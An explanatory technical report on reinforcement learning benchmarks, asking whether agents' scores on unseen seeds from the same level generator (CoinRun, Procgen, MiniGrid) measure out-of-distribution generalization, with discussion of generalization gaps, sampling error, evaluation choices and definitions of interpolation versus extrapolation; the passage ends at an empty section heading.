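# Do held-out levels from the same generator test out-of-distribution generalization?

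## Levels, seeds and generators: how agents are trained and tested

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Much of the research uses simple video games. Since about 2018, researchers have often used a program to generate the levels of these games, because it can supply as many as they want and they can keep some back for testing.

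In CoinRun, one such game, a character starts at the far left of a platform level and must reach a single coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 200 CoinRun levels. Their best agent averaged 9.67 out of 10 points on those levels and 8.72 on levels drawn from the game's whole supply, nearly all of which were new to it. Only the coin earns points, so an average of 8.72 means the agent reached it in about 87% of attempts.

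This success leaves it unclear whether the agent learned to play platform levels in a way that would carry over to levels drawn by hand or built by another program, or learned to play only the levels this program builds. Researchers call a test level out of distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training levels, and they want agents to succeed on such levels. The agent scored 8.72 on new levels from the same source as the training levels. The rest of this report is about whether such a score is evidence of out-of-distribution success.

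### Policies, episodes and returns

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs a probability for each of 15 possible actions. Each choice of action is one timestep.

An episode is one attempt at a level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version of CoinRun, in which an episode ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. During training, most algorithms count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, but the scores papers report for these games are usually plain sums, averaged over many episodes.

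During training, the agent plays for a while, the algorithm changes the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable, and the cycle repeats. Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any single update.

A return is hard to interpret without a floor to compare it with. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games including CoinRun, and measured the floor for each game by training a policy with the picture blanked out. They put CoinRun's floor at 5 points, which means a blind policy gets the coin about half the time. The best agent of Klein and colleagues achieved 93% of the possible improvement over that floor on its training levels and 74% on the full supply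 of levels.

### From a seed to a level

A generator is a program that turns a number, called a seed, into a playable level. The seed fixes every random choice the generator makes, so the same seed always gives the same level. In the original CoinRun, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, each with equal chance. The difficulty influences the remaining choices, such as the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The Procgen version also varies the backgrounds and artwork. The generator always puts the coin at the far right end, which becomes important when researchers move it.

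The original CoinRun has 2³² possible seeds, a little over four billion. Their order has no useful meaning, so level 17 need not resemble level 18 any more than it resembles level 90,000. Researchers also use "seed" for the number that starts a training run, so a result "over six seeds" usually comes from six separately trained agents, not from six levels.

Some generators let the user set properties such as the size of a maze, the colour of an object or the angle of the camera, in addition to the seed. *DiscoGen* (2026), a paper that applies procedural generation to machine-learning research tasks, describes environments of this type as ones where a small number of configuration variables defines each level. A user who controls these variables can train on small mazes and test on large ones. With control of only the seed, the user can choose which levels go into training but cannot directly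 choose what they are like.

### The contextual decision process

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe both kinds of generator in one formal framework. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. This process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a rule for the reward, and a distribution over starting states. A single CoinRun level is a Markov decision process.

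A contextual Markov decision process is a collection of Markov decision processes, each labeled by a context c that stays fixed during an episode. The context may be a seed or a list of parameter values. It can affect where the agent starts, how the world responds, what earns reward and what the agent observes; only the set of actions is common to all members. A probability distribution p(c) gives the chance that an episode uses context c. All of CoinRun is one contextual process, and each choice of c picks out one level. The agent need not observe c, and in Procgen it sees only the image on the screen.

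Training and testing differ in the contexts they allow. Take any set of contexts C′ from the full set C. Restricting the game to C′ means drawing contexts with probability

p′(c) = p(c) / Z for c in C′, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that p gives to C′. The division only makes the probabilities add up to one again. The expected return of policy π on the set C′ is then

R(π, C′) = the average, over contexts c drawn from p′, of the return that π earns on level c.

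A researcher picks a training set C_train and a test set C_test, trains a policy π on C_train alone, and measures R(π, C_test). The test is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the test levels. In the standard Procgen set-up, p′ is uniform over 200 seeds during training and uniform over all seeds during testing. This is a same-generator test, because the generator and its settings are the same in both.

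The generalization gap is the difference between two of these returns:

Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

For the CoinRun agent in the opening example, the gap is 9.67 − 8.72 = 0.95 points, which is fairly typical for the game. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports scores of 9.3 on training levels and 8.5 on test levels for plain PPO, a gap of 0.8.

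Nobody can play four billion levels, so both returns are estimates from samples. Klein and colleagues evaluated each trained agent on 100 parallel copies of the game for each set of levels. If each copy contributed one episode, the random choice of levels would shift a single agent's test score by about a third of a point either way, which is large enough to matter when the gap is 0.95. Averaging over several trained agents reduces this error. Cobbe and colleagues averaged 10,000 episodes for each data point in their 2019 paper, which makes the error ten times smaller than with 100 episodes.

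A bad agent can also have a small gap. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will do about equally badly everywhere, so its gap will be near zero. A less extreme case appears in Klein and colleagues' results on Heist, a game of locks and keys in a maze. The agent that did best on CoinRun averaged 3.95 on the training levels of Heist and 2.28 on the test distribution, a gap of 1.67. A simpler agent did better on both, averaging 7.57 and 3.58, but had a larger gap of 3.99. The gap also shrinks if the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, even if the policy is no better. For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by their return on the test levels and using the gap as a secondary measure, to break ties or where it matters most that performance does not drop after training.

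### Why researchers began to hold levels back

For years, reinforcement learning researchers did not use a separate test set. They usually trained an agent on a game from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, and reported its score on that same game. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, testing on the training data would be an elementary mistake. This was easy to overlook in Atari because a high score in a difficult game looks like skill, even though an agent that meets nearly identical situations in every episode can also earn one by remembering which actions worked where.

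Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a single hand-made level of a game modelled on Zelda. The agents came close to the maximum score on that level. On other levels they often scored below a policy that pressed buttons at random, and training on four levels instead of one raised the test scores only marginally. An agent that had learned nothing transferable should do about as well as random play, so these agents had learned habits that lowered their scores on other levels.

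One remedy for memorization was to add noise to the game, for instance by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action or varying the starting position. In the 2019 paper, Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments on generated mazes in which these measures often failed to prevent memorization. The other remedy was to test agents on levels kept out of training. The Sonic benchmark of 2018 divided the levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into a training set and a test set, and allowed agents up to a million timesteps of extra practice on the test levels. But a commercial game has a limited number of levels. Agents struggled to generalize from the few available for training, and progress was hard to measure.

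CoinRun addressed the shortage of levels by generating them, so experimenters could choose how many to train on and still have unseen levels for a zero-shot test. Agents with a small network overfit when trained on 100 levels, solving 99% of those levels but 67% of unseen ones. This gap shrinks as the training set grows.

A year later, Cobbe and colleagues ran an ablation on Procgen, removing the random choice of levels to find out what it contributed. In normal Procgen training, every episode uses a freshly drawn level. In the ablation, every episode began on the same level, and the agent moved through further levels in the same order until it failed. Training on an Atari game works roughly this way. The sequence had no set end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any of the games.

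When the agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, their scores rose, and in most of the 16 games they learned to get through the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on the same games with a random sequence of levels. Scores collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the underlying distribution of levels. The experiment used the easier of Procgen's two difficulty settings, so hard levels probably don't explain the collapse. The agents had trained on few levels and had always met them in the same order, and the experiment can't show which of these hurt their scores more. Either way, the training scores alone could not have revealed how little the agents had learned about the games as a whole.

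### The Procgen protocol

Procgen came with a recommended procedure, and most later work follows it. Each game's generator has an easy and a hard setting, called modes. The agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million timesteps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million timesteps in easy mode. It then plays test levels drawn from the full distribution of the same mode, with no further training. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because that is near the point where generalization begins to take effect. They added easy mode for people with less computing power. A run takes about 3 hours of GPU time in easy mode and 24 in hard mode.

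In the original CoinRun, an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to solve a level. If episodes in the easy Procgen version are about as long, an agent trained for 25 million timesteps on 200 levels plays each level between 250 and 2,500 times, so it has ample opportunity to memorize the levels.

The full distribution includes the training levels, but this hardly matters because, with 2³² equally likely seeds, a random draw would hit one of the 200 training seeds only about once in 21 million episodes. Some researchers exclude them anyway. *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* (2021) tests only on easy levels outside the training set. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, training on seeds 0 to 199 and testing on seeds from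 200 upwards. Their PPO baseline scores 8.8 on unseen CoinRun levels, close to the 8.5 reported in 2020.

Other departures from the protocol do change what a score means. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also trains on 200 Procgen levels for 25 million timesteps, but it takes half the levels from easy mode and half from hard, and its main results are returns on those same 200 levels. That may be a good way to compare how well algorithms learn, but it involves no held-out levels, so the results are not comparable to scores such as 8.72 or 8.8.

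## What a score on unseen seeds measures

A score such as 8.72 on new CoinRun levels is an average over a sample of levels, much as a poll result is an average over a sample of voters. What it is evidence of depends on the population behind the sample. The argument that it says nothing about out-of-distribution success has three premises:

1. The training seeds and the test seeds are independent draws from one distribution, the generator's.
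2. The average return on the test levels therefore estimates the agent's average return over everything the generator makes, with each level weighted by how often it comes up.
3. Out-of-distribution generalization concerns the agent's average return on levels from some other distribution.

A same-generator test does not measure out-of-distribution generalization. Let r(π, c) be the return of policy π on level c, let p be the generator's distribution over levels, and let q be a different distribution. The test estimates R_p(π), the sum of p(c) · r(π, c) over all levels. A policy generalizes out of distribution if R_q(π), the same sum with q in place of p, is high. Every test level is drawn from p, so the test score does not depend on q.

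Premise 1 is true by design in most of these benchmarks. In the 2019 CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues say that training and test levels come from the same distribution, so they can treat the gap between the two scores as the extent of overfitting. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, train on the first 200 seeds instead of drawing them at random. The order of the seeds has no meaning, so this should be as good as a random draw, although papers that use the same 200 seeds also share anything unusual about them.

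Two agents could behave identically on every level the generator can make and differently on all other levels. Their expected scores on unseen seeds would be equal, so no number of unseen seeds could distinguish them. Real agents that do well on unseen seeds may also tend to do well on levels the generator can't make, but a researcher could only discover this by testing them on such levels.

The conclusion is slightly too strong for mild shifts. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the new distribution makes no level more than w times as likely as the generator does. Then the agent's shortfall from a perfect score can grow by at most a factor of w:

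1 − R_q(π) ≤ w · (1 − R_p(π)).

The CoinRun agent's shortfall on this scale is 0.128. If a new distribution at most doubles the probability of any level (w = 2), the shortfall is at most 0.256, so the agent still averages at least 7.44 points out of 10 (taking 8.72 as exact). At w = 8 the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall, so it guarantees nothing. If the new distribution includes a level the generator cannot make, p(c) is zero for that level and no value of w satisfies the condition.

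### Are 200 training levels a different distribution?

The best objection to the argument is to premise 1. Procgen's easy mode trains on 200 seeds and tests on all seeds. Formally, the training and test seeds have different distributions, and Kirk and colleagues describe them that way when they introduce their framework. By this description, every score on unseen seeds is an out-of-distribution score.

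The same objection, however, applies to any held-out test. When someone trains an image classifier on 50,000 photographs, the training distribution also gives every other photograph a probability of zero, but nobody calls a random held-out photograph out of distribution for that reason. Whether a test example is out of distribution depends on where the training examples came from. Later in their survey, Kirk and colleagues describe the 200 seeds as a uniform random sample from the full set, and compare the set-up to the usual supervised learning assumption that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed.

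The 200 training levels differ from the generator's full output only by sampling error. If half of all levels have some property, the share in a random set of 200 will typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points, and in a set of 10,000 by half a point. An agent's score can suffer much more than this, because training reinforces whatever works on those particular levels, including coincidences. For example, a certain background might happen to appear only where jumping is the right move. Such coincidences become rarer as the training set grows. Adding training levels therefore closes a gap caused by sampling error, but it may not close one caused by a real difference between two generators, however many levels the first one supplies.

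Learning from 200 levels is still hard, and *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) analyses the problem in Bayesian terms. An agent that has seen only a few contexts has evidence that fits many possible games, and on a new level it cannot know which of them it is playing. Even a fully observable game then becomes, in effect, partially observable, because the agent doesn't know how the game behaves in contexts it has not met. This explains well why agents struggle on unseen seeds, but the uncertainty is still about the contexts of one game, and more levels from the same generator reduce it.

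### What happens when researchers add training levels

Cobbe and colleagues ran the relevant experiment in both of their papers. For the CoinRun paper they trained agents on sets of different sizes, always for the same number of timesteps within a game, and scored each agent on its own levels and on new ones. They did the same for RandomMazes, a game in which the agent sees only a small patch of a maze around itself. These are their results for the larger of two networks they tried on CoinRun, which they also used for the mazes, as percentages:

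| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In both games, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels disappears with enough training levels. The CoinRun agents with an unlimited supply met about two million different levels, only around 0.05% of the available seeds, so they closed the gap by learning something that held for the generator's output in general. The number of levels needed depends on the game. CoinRun's gap is about two points at 4,000 training levels, while the maze agents are still 12 points worse on new levels at 16,000.

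An agent can do almost as well on unseen levels as on training levels and still have a mediocre score. When the smaller network trained on an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels, it solved 90.9% of levels in training and 90.0% in testing. It failed on about one level in ten whether or not the level was new, so the remaining failures had to do with what the network could learn in the time available.

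For the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million timesteps of training. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score also rose with the size of the training set once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, by contrast, more examples usually make the training set harder to fit. The researchers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum in large sets, where the easier levels teach skills that help with the harder ones, provided the agent generalizes between training levels.

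Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, found much the same for Super Mario Bros. They trained agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. An agent rewarded only for progress and winning won 9.1% of the test levels after training on 100 levels and 64.8% after training on 50,000, with almost no gain beyond 10,000. An agent also rewarded for collecting coins and power-ups went from 20.2% to 85.5%. A third, with a bonus for killing enemies, peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68.0% with 50,000. All agents had the same total training time, so those with more levels practised less on each, which the researchers suggest as one possible reason for the fall.

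The Mario percentages count a level as won if any of an agent's ten attempts succeeds. If every level were equally hard, an 18% chance of success per attempt would give a score of about 85.5%. Arimura and colleagues also kept only test levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies, and they mention no such filter for the training levels. If there was none, the test is slightly shifted towards busy levels, though the generator can make all of them. They don't report scores on the training levels either, so the experiment shows that training on more levels helps, but not whether the gap between training and test scores closes.

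Kirk and colleagues treat training on a few levels and training on nearly all of them as separate evaluation protocols. They argue that in a game where the user controls only the seed, the number of training levels is the only meaningful choice, and the full distribution is the only meaningful test set. Procgen's recommended procedure uses few enough training levels that an agent can overfit to them. The other protocol, common in games such as MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds, is to train on all levels except those from some held-out seeds. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalization because it rules out little besides memorization. They still think it should be standard practice throughout reinforcement learning, because it resembles more real uses than testing an agent in the same environment it trained in.

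Two algorithms that both reach 98% when trained on unlimited levels may score very differently when trained on only 200. The one that scores higher has learned more from each level, which Kirk and colleagues call context-efficiency. This is useful to know when levels are hard to produce, but the levels that the more efficient algorithm has learned to handle still all come from one generator.

### Features that rarely appear

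An average score over the generator's levels can hide complete failure on some of them. If 1% of a game's levels contain a certain kind of trap, the chance that 200 random training levels include none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If only 0.1% of levels contain the trap, the chance is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so most agents trained on 200 levels would never have seen it. With the 500 training levels of Procgen's hard mode, the chance of missing the rarer trap is still 0.61.

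An agent that fails every level with the trap loses at most 1% of the maximum score in the first case and 0.1% in the second. On CoinRun's scale that is 0.1 or 0.01 points, too little to notice in the average when the choice of 100 test levels alone can move a score by about a third of a point. The average is still correct for the generator's output, where the trap is rare, but it would mislead someone who planned to use the agent where such traps are common. On a test made up entirely of levels with the 1% trap, w is 100, and an agent that scores 99% on unseen seeds can score zero.

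Reporting the worst result instead of the average can still miss rare failures. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a policy's score is its lowest return over N random seeds. The stated reasons are that a lucky starting position can no longer inflate the score, and that the search can drop a bad policy after a few runs. A single failure therefore counts in full, but only if one of the sampled seeds produces it. Ten random levels have about a 10% chance of including the trap that appears in 1% of levels, and a hundred have about a 63% chance.

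Researchers can build the unusual levels themselves if they control the generator, but Procgen users control only the seed. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) therefore used MiniGrid, where a list of parameters fixes the position and appearance of every object, and reported performance separately for 200 held-out levels and for edge cases of the same game. *DRED* (2024) likewise added shifted tests to the ordinary one, using sets of edge cases with larger layouts or different amounts of moss and lava.

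### Seeds that produce the same level

A new seed guarantees a new level only if no two seeds give the same one. Suppose a generator can make K different layouts, all equally likely, and an agent trains on n seeds. A given training seed misses the layout of a given test level with probability 1 − 1/K, and all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. The expected share of test levels whose layout the agent has already seen is therefore

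1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

If a generator has 1,000 equally likely layouts and an agent trains on 200 seeds, on average 18% of unseen seeds will produce a layout the agent already saw in training. The share is 63% with 200 possible layouts and 2% with 10,000. In the 1,000-layout case, it is higher if some layouts come up more often than others.

When a generator can produce only a few levels, test levels may repeat training levels. Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, faced this problem with MiniGrid's SimpleCrossing, in which the agent crosses walls that each have one opening. SimpleCrossing has few possible layouts, so they added small random changes to the numbers the agent receives to ensure that the test observations had never appeared in training. The layouts stayed the same, so an agent that has memorized a route and tolerates a little noise can still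 follow that route. The test therefore measures robustness to noise more than generalization to new mazes.

Moulin and colleagues add no noise to CoinRun because, they say, its design ensures that two seeds never give the same level. Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced CoinRun, claim only that random draws from 2³² seeds are unlikely to collide, which doesn't rule out two different seeds producing the same level. The number of seeds only puts an upper limit on the number of different levels. For CoinRun that limit is so high, and a level involves so many separate choices, that exact duplicates are probably too rare to affect a score. It would still be worth generating a large number of levels and counting the duplicates, which takes a few minutes of computing.

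Overlap is harder to measure when levels are not exact duplicates. Two levels can differ in their background and the position of one crate yet require the same sequence of moves. No formula gives the amount of this overlap in a test, because it depends on which situations the agent treats as the same. Arimura and colleagues similarly note that their Mario experiment varied the number of training levels without measuring how diverse the levels were.

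### How precise the estimate is

Within its limits, a score on unseen seeds can be very reliable. Suppose a policy is fixed, each return lies between 0 and 1, and a researcher plays one episode on each of m independently drawn test levels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the chance of the sample average missing the true average by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2mε²).

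Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / 2m). For 1,000 test levels the margin is 0.043, and for 100 it is 0.136. So if an agent averages 0.87 on 1,000 new levels, its true average is between about 0.83 and 0.91, with 95% confidence. The margin holds regardless of the game, the network or how training went.

The margin of error on a test score assumes that the policy was fixed before the test levels were used. If a researcher tries 20 policies on the same 1,000 levels and reports the best, the margin that covers all 20 at once is 0.058. The margin also assumes that the levels are separate draws, since ten episodes on each of 100 levels give less information than 1,000 different levels. The score describes only one trained policy. Another run of the same algorithm could produce a policy with a quite different average, so a claim about the algorithm requires several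 runs.

A million test levels would shrink the margin on R_p to 0.0014, but we would know no more about R_q than before, except through the bound for mild shifts.

### Reading scores against random play

A return needs a floor for comparison, even as a measure of success on the generator's own levels. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes using the return of a policy that picks among the 15 actions at random, instead of Procgen's blind-policy floors. The random policy is measured on the same levels and with the same evaluation code as the trained agent.

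Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels in each of eight Procgen games. There were six runs per game, three for each of two networks, and each run lasted 8 million timesteps, about a third of the usual 25 million. He then tested every agent on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels in two ways. One can either sample an action according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is known as greedy selection. These are held-out returns for three of the games:

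| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In all six Miner runs, the same trained networks score five times as high as a random policy when their actions are sampled, but lower than a random policy when their actions are chosen greedily. A reader who saw only the greedy score would conclude that the agents had learned nothing they could use on new levels. In Fruitbot, greedy selection scores higher than sampling. Neither score can be converted into the other, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

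Keshari tentatively suggests that the greedy scores are low because an agent with only a slight preference for one action takes that action every time, and may repeat a failing move where random play would eventually reach the goal. He also tested another explanation, that a policy's preference for moving left, for example, may be split among several actions that all move left, so that a different action has the highest probability. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the scores in Miner or Heist, which is evidence against the second explanation but does not establish the first.

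The results are more troubling for Heist. Each level is worth 0 or 10 points, so a return of 2.88 means that the trained agents completed about 29% of new levels, compared with 32% for random play. The difference is within the margin of error. Keshari also trained Heist agents for the usual 25 million timesteps. Their average on the training levels rose to 6.94, well above the 3.54 that random play scored on those levels, but their average on new levels was 3.00. No measurable part of their improvement over random play carried over to new levels, even though their score there was 43% of their training score. Klein and colleagues' simpler Heist agent beat its rival with 3.58 on the full distribution, which also looks less impressive next to random play, although a comparison between two sets of evaluation code can only be rough.

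Keshari's CoinRun agents are another case of weak agents with a small gap. After 8 million timesteps their gap was 0.02 points, but they averaged only 5.72 on new levels, compared with 3.28 for random play and 5 for the blind policy.

The paper is a preprint by a single author with a small training budget, and its agents are weak. They average 0.19 on held-out levels, on a scale where 0 is Procgen's blind-policy floor and 1 is roughly the best possible score. Keshari left out the reward scaling that such agents normally train with, and his longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game while the shorter ones used 16, so training time isn't the only difference between them. He also wrote his statistical analysis plan after seeing a first round of results. Drawing all test episodes from 100 levels limits what we can infer about the full distribution, but it affects the comparison with random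 play less, because both policies faced the same levels. The Heist result has some outside support, since Keshari reads the Procgen paper's curve for new Heist levels as ending near 2. The Miner result may well be specific to agents that have trained too little to form firm preferences.

Published scores mostly come from sampling the agent's actions. Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods. In nine, the evaluation code doesn't explicitly choose sampling but inherits it from a default setting or from the training code. Keshari does not claim that this made any published number wrong. For agents that don't strongly favor one action, sampling tends to give higher scores than always taking the most probable action.

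Six of the eleven projects also report a running average of test episodes played during training. This average mixes several versions of the policy, so the margin of error for a fixed policy doesn't strictly apply. Keshari did not measure how far these averages are from the finished agents' scores.

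## What counts as interpolation and what counts as out of distribution

Success on unseen seeds does not measure out-of-distribution generalization, because the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Sceptics often dismiss such success as "only interpolation", meaning that the training levels surround the test levels and the agent only has to fill small gaps between situations it already knows. Whether the test levels do lie between the training levels is a separate question. The answer depends on how one describes a level, and by one standard definition an unseen level almost never lies between the training levels.

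### Friction and gravity

Kirk and colleagues explain the terms with a simulated world in which friction and gravity can both vary. In each training environment, either friction or gravity is fixed at 1 and the other takes a value from 0.5 to 1, so the agent never trains with both below 1.

Testing on friction 0.5 with gravity 1 is interpolation, because training covers that setting. Testing on friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 or 0.9 is combinatorial interpolation, because each value occurs in training but never in that combination. Testing on friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training ranges.

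Kirk and colleagues also define these terms geometrically, but their geometric definition of combinatorial interpolation excludes both of their combinatorial examples. Under this definition, a test setting is combinatorial interpolation if it lies outside the training set but inside the training set's convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. Here the hull is a triangle with (friction, gravity) corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). A setting within the two ranges lies in this triangle only if friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, and the two examples add up to 1.0 and 1.4. A setting of 0.8 for both, which is not one of their examples, would satisfy both definitions.

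| Friction | Gravity | Pair occurs in training | Each value occurs in training | Inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | no | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes | no |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | no | no | no |

With two factors, the hull covers half of the combinations. If d factors vary one at a time in this way, it covers only 1/d! of them, which is a sixth for three factors and less than 1% for five. With several factors, the two definitions therefore differ on almost every combination. It makes more sense to follow the examples and define combinatorial interpolation as any unseen combination of values that each occurred in training.

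Some factors, such as colour or game mode, have no natural order, so no value lies between two others. A test value is either one the agent trained on or a new one. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest kind of test, and unseen combinations that involve an unordered factor to be somewhat harder. They expect new values of an unordered factor to be the hardest, harder than values beyond the training range of an ordered factor. This ranking is a judgement, though experiments with held-out ranges can check parts of it.

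Seeds have no meaningful order either, so anyone who calls success on unseen seeds "interpolation" must be describing the levels by something other than their seeds.

### Changing the frequencies or changing the support

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) classifies tests by whether the training distribution could have produced the test cases. The paper is about prediction and imitation learning, but its definitions also apply to levels. In the mildest kind of shift, the same cases are possible in training and testing, but their frequencies differ. If no case is more than some fixed number of times as likely in testing as in training, a mathematical guarantee is possible. The bound with the factor w in the previous section is a simple example. A shift is out of support if the test distribution gives positive probability to cases that had zero probability in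 training.

Netanyahu and colleagues use "extrapolation" to mean out-of-support shift, and they treat unseen combinations of familiar values as a special case of it. So Kirk and colleagues would call a test with friction and gravity both at 0.5 a type of interpolation, while Netanyahu and colleagues would call it a type of extrapolation, even though they would agree on every fact about the test. A reader who sees either word in an abstract has to find out which values the agent trained on.

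A test can interpolate between training values and still fall outside the training distribution's support. Suppose an agent trains with friction from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1. Testing it at 0.75 is interpolation, because 0.75 lies between values it has seen, but the training generator never produces that value.

Extrapolation can stay within the support of the training data, because one can also extrapolate from whole distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a training method based on this idea. Suppose a trap appears in 10% of levels from one training source and 20% of levels from another. Mixing the sources can give any frequency from 10% to 20%. Doubling the second distribution and subtracting the first gives 30%, which no mixture can reach, even if both sources can make every level involved. The subtraction can also give impossible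 results, as the paper acknowledges. A feature that appears in 30% of levels from the first source and 10% from the second would get a frequency of −10%.

Unseen seeds involve neither kind of shift, because the generator and its settings stay the same.

### Why a new level is usually outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, dispute the assumption that ordinary test examples lie between the training examples. They define a new example as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data or on its edge, and as extrapolation otherwise. They argue that when the data have more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull, even if they come from the same distribution. By this standard, success on unseen seeds is nearly always extrapolation.

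Suppose each level has many independent, continuous properties, such as the width of its first gap, and an agent trains on 200 random levels. A new level falls outside the training range on a given property only if it sets a new minimum or maximum, which has a chance of 2 in 201. With 100 properties, the chance that a new level stays within the training range on all of them is (199/201)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it lands inside the convex hull of the training levels is smaller, because the hull fills only part of the box formed by those ranges. With 200 or more properties, that chance is zero, because 200 points span at most 199 dimensions and their hull has no volume, just as three points in a room form a flat triangle.

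More training data makes a new point more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training points, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. If the number of training points stays below 2^(d/2)/d, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull goes to zero as d grows. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. A Procgen image has 12,288 values (64 by 64 pixels in three colours), and an agent in easy mode trains on about 25 million images.

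Game images do not fill a ball evenly, so the theorem is only suggestive for them. Balestriero and colleagues counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images in three standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs). The share fell exponentially as they included more pixels, and became negligible well before they included the whole image.

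Having images vary in only a few ways, such as the position and pose of an object, does not by itself put new images inside the hull. Those few variables trace out a curved surface in pixel space, and the hull depends on how many dimensions the surface bends through. The Risk Extrapolation paper illustrates this in its appendix with a circle, where a single angle fixes each point. If the training data are points on the circle, any new point on it lies outside their hull unless it coincides with one of them. The appendix uses the same definition and concludes that generalization in high dimensions requires extrapolation, even when training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. It attributes this to data that vary in many ways, but points on its circle vary in only one, so the example better fits the account of Balestriero and colleagues.

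A trained network might still rearrange the images internally so that new ones fall between old ones. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues used an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, whose internal representation describes each image with 512 numbers. They selected some of these numbers at random and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Numbers selected | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
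|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

They conclude that a test example's position relative to the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on it, since image classifiers do very well on test sets that lie almost entirely outside the hull. This weakens the objection that unseen seeds only test interpolation, but it doesn't show that they test out-of-distribution generalization. If every ordinary test set in high dimensions requires extrapolation, then same-generator and shifted tests both require it, and calling a test "extrapolation" doesn't distinguish between them.

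"Interpolation" can also reasonably be read less literally, to mean only that the test levels are similar to the training levels. I.i.d. test levels do tend to be similar to training levels in many respects, but checking the claim requires specifying which respects count, and that choice often determines whether the test levels qualify as interpolation.

### Pixels, parameters and internal representations

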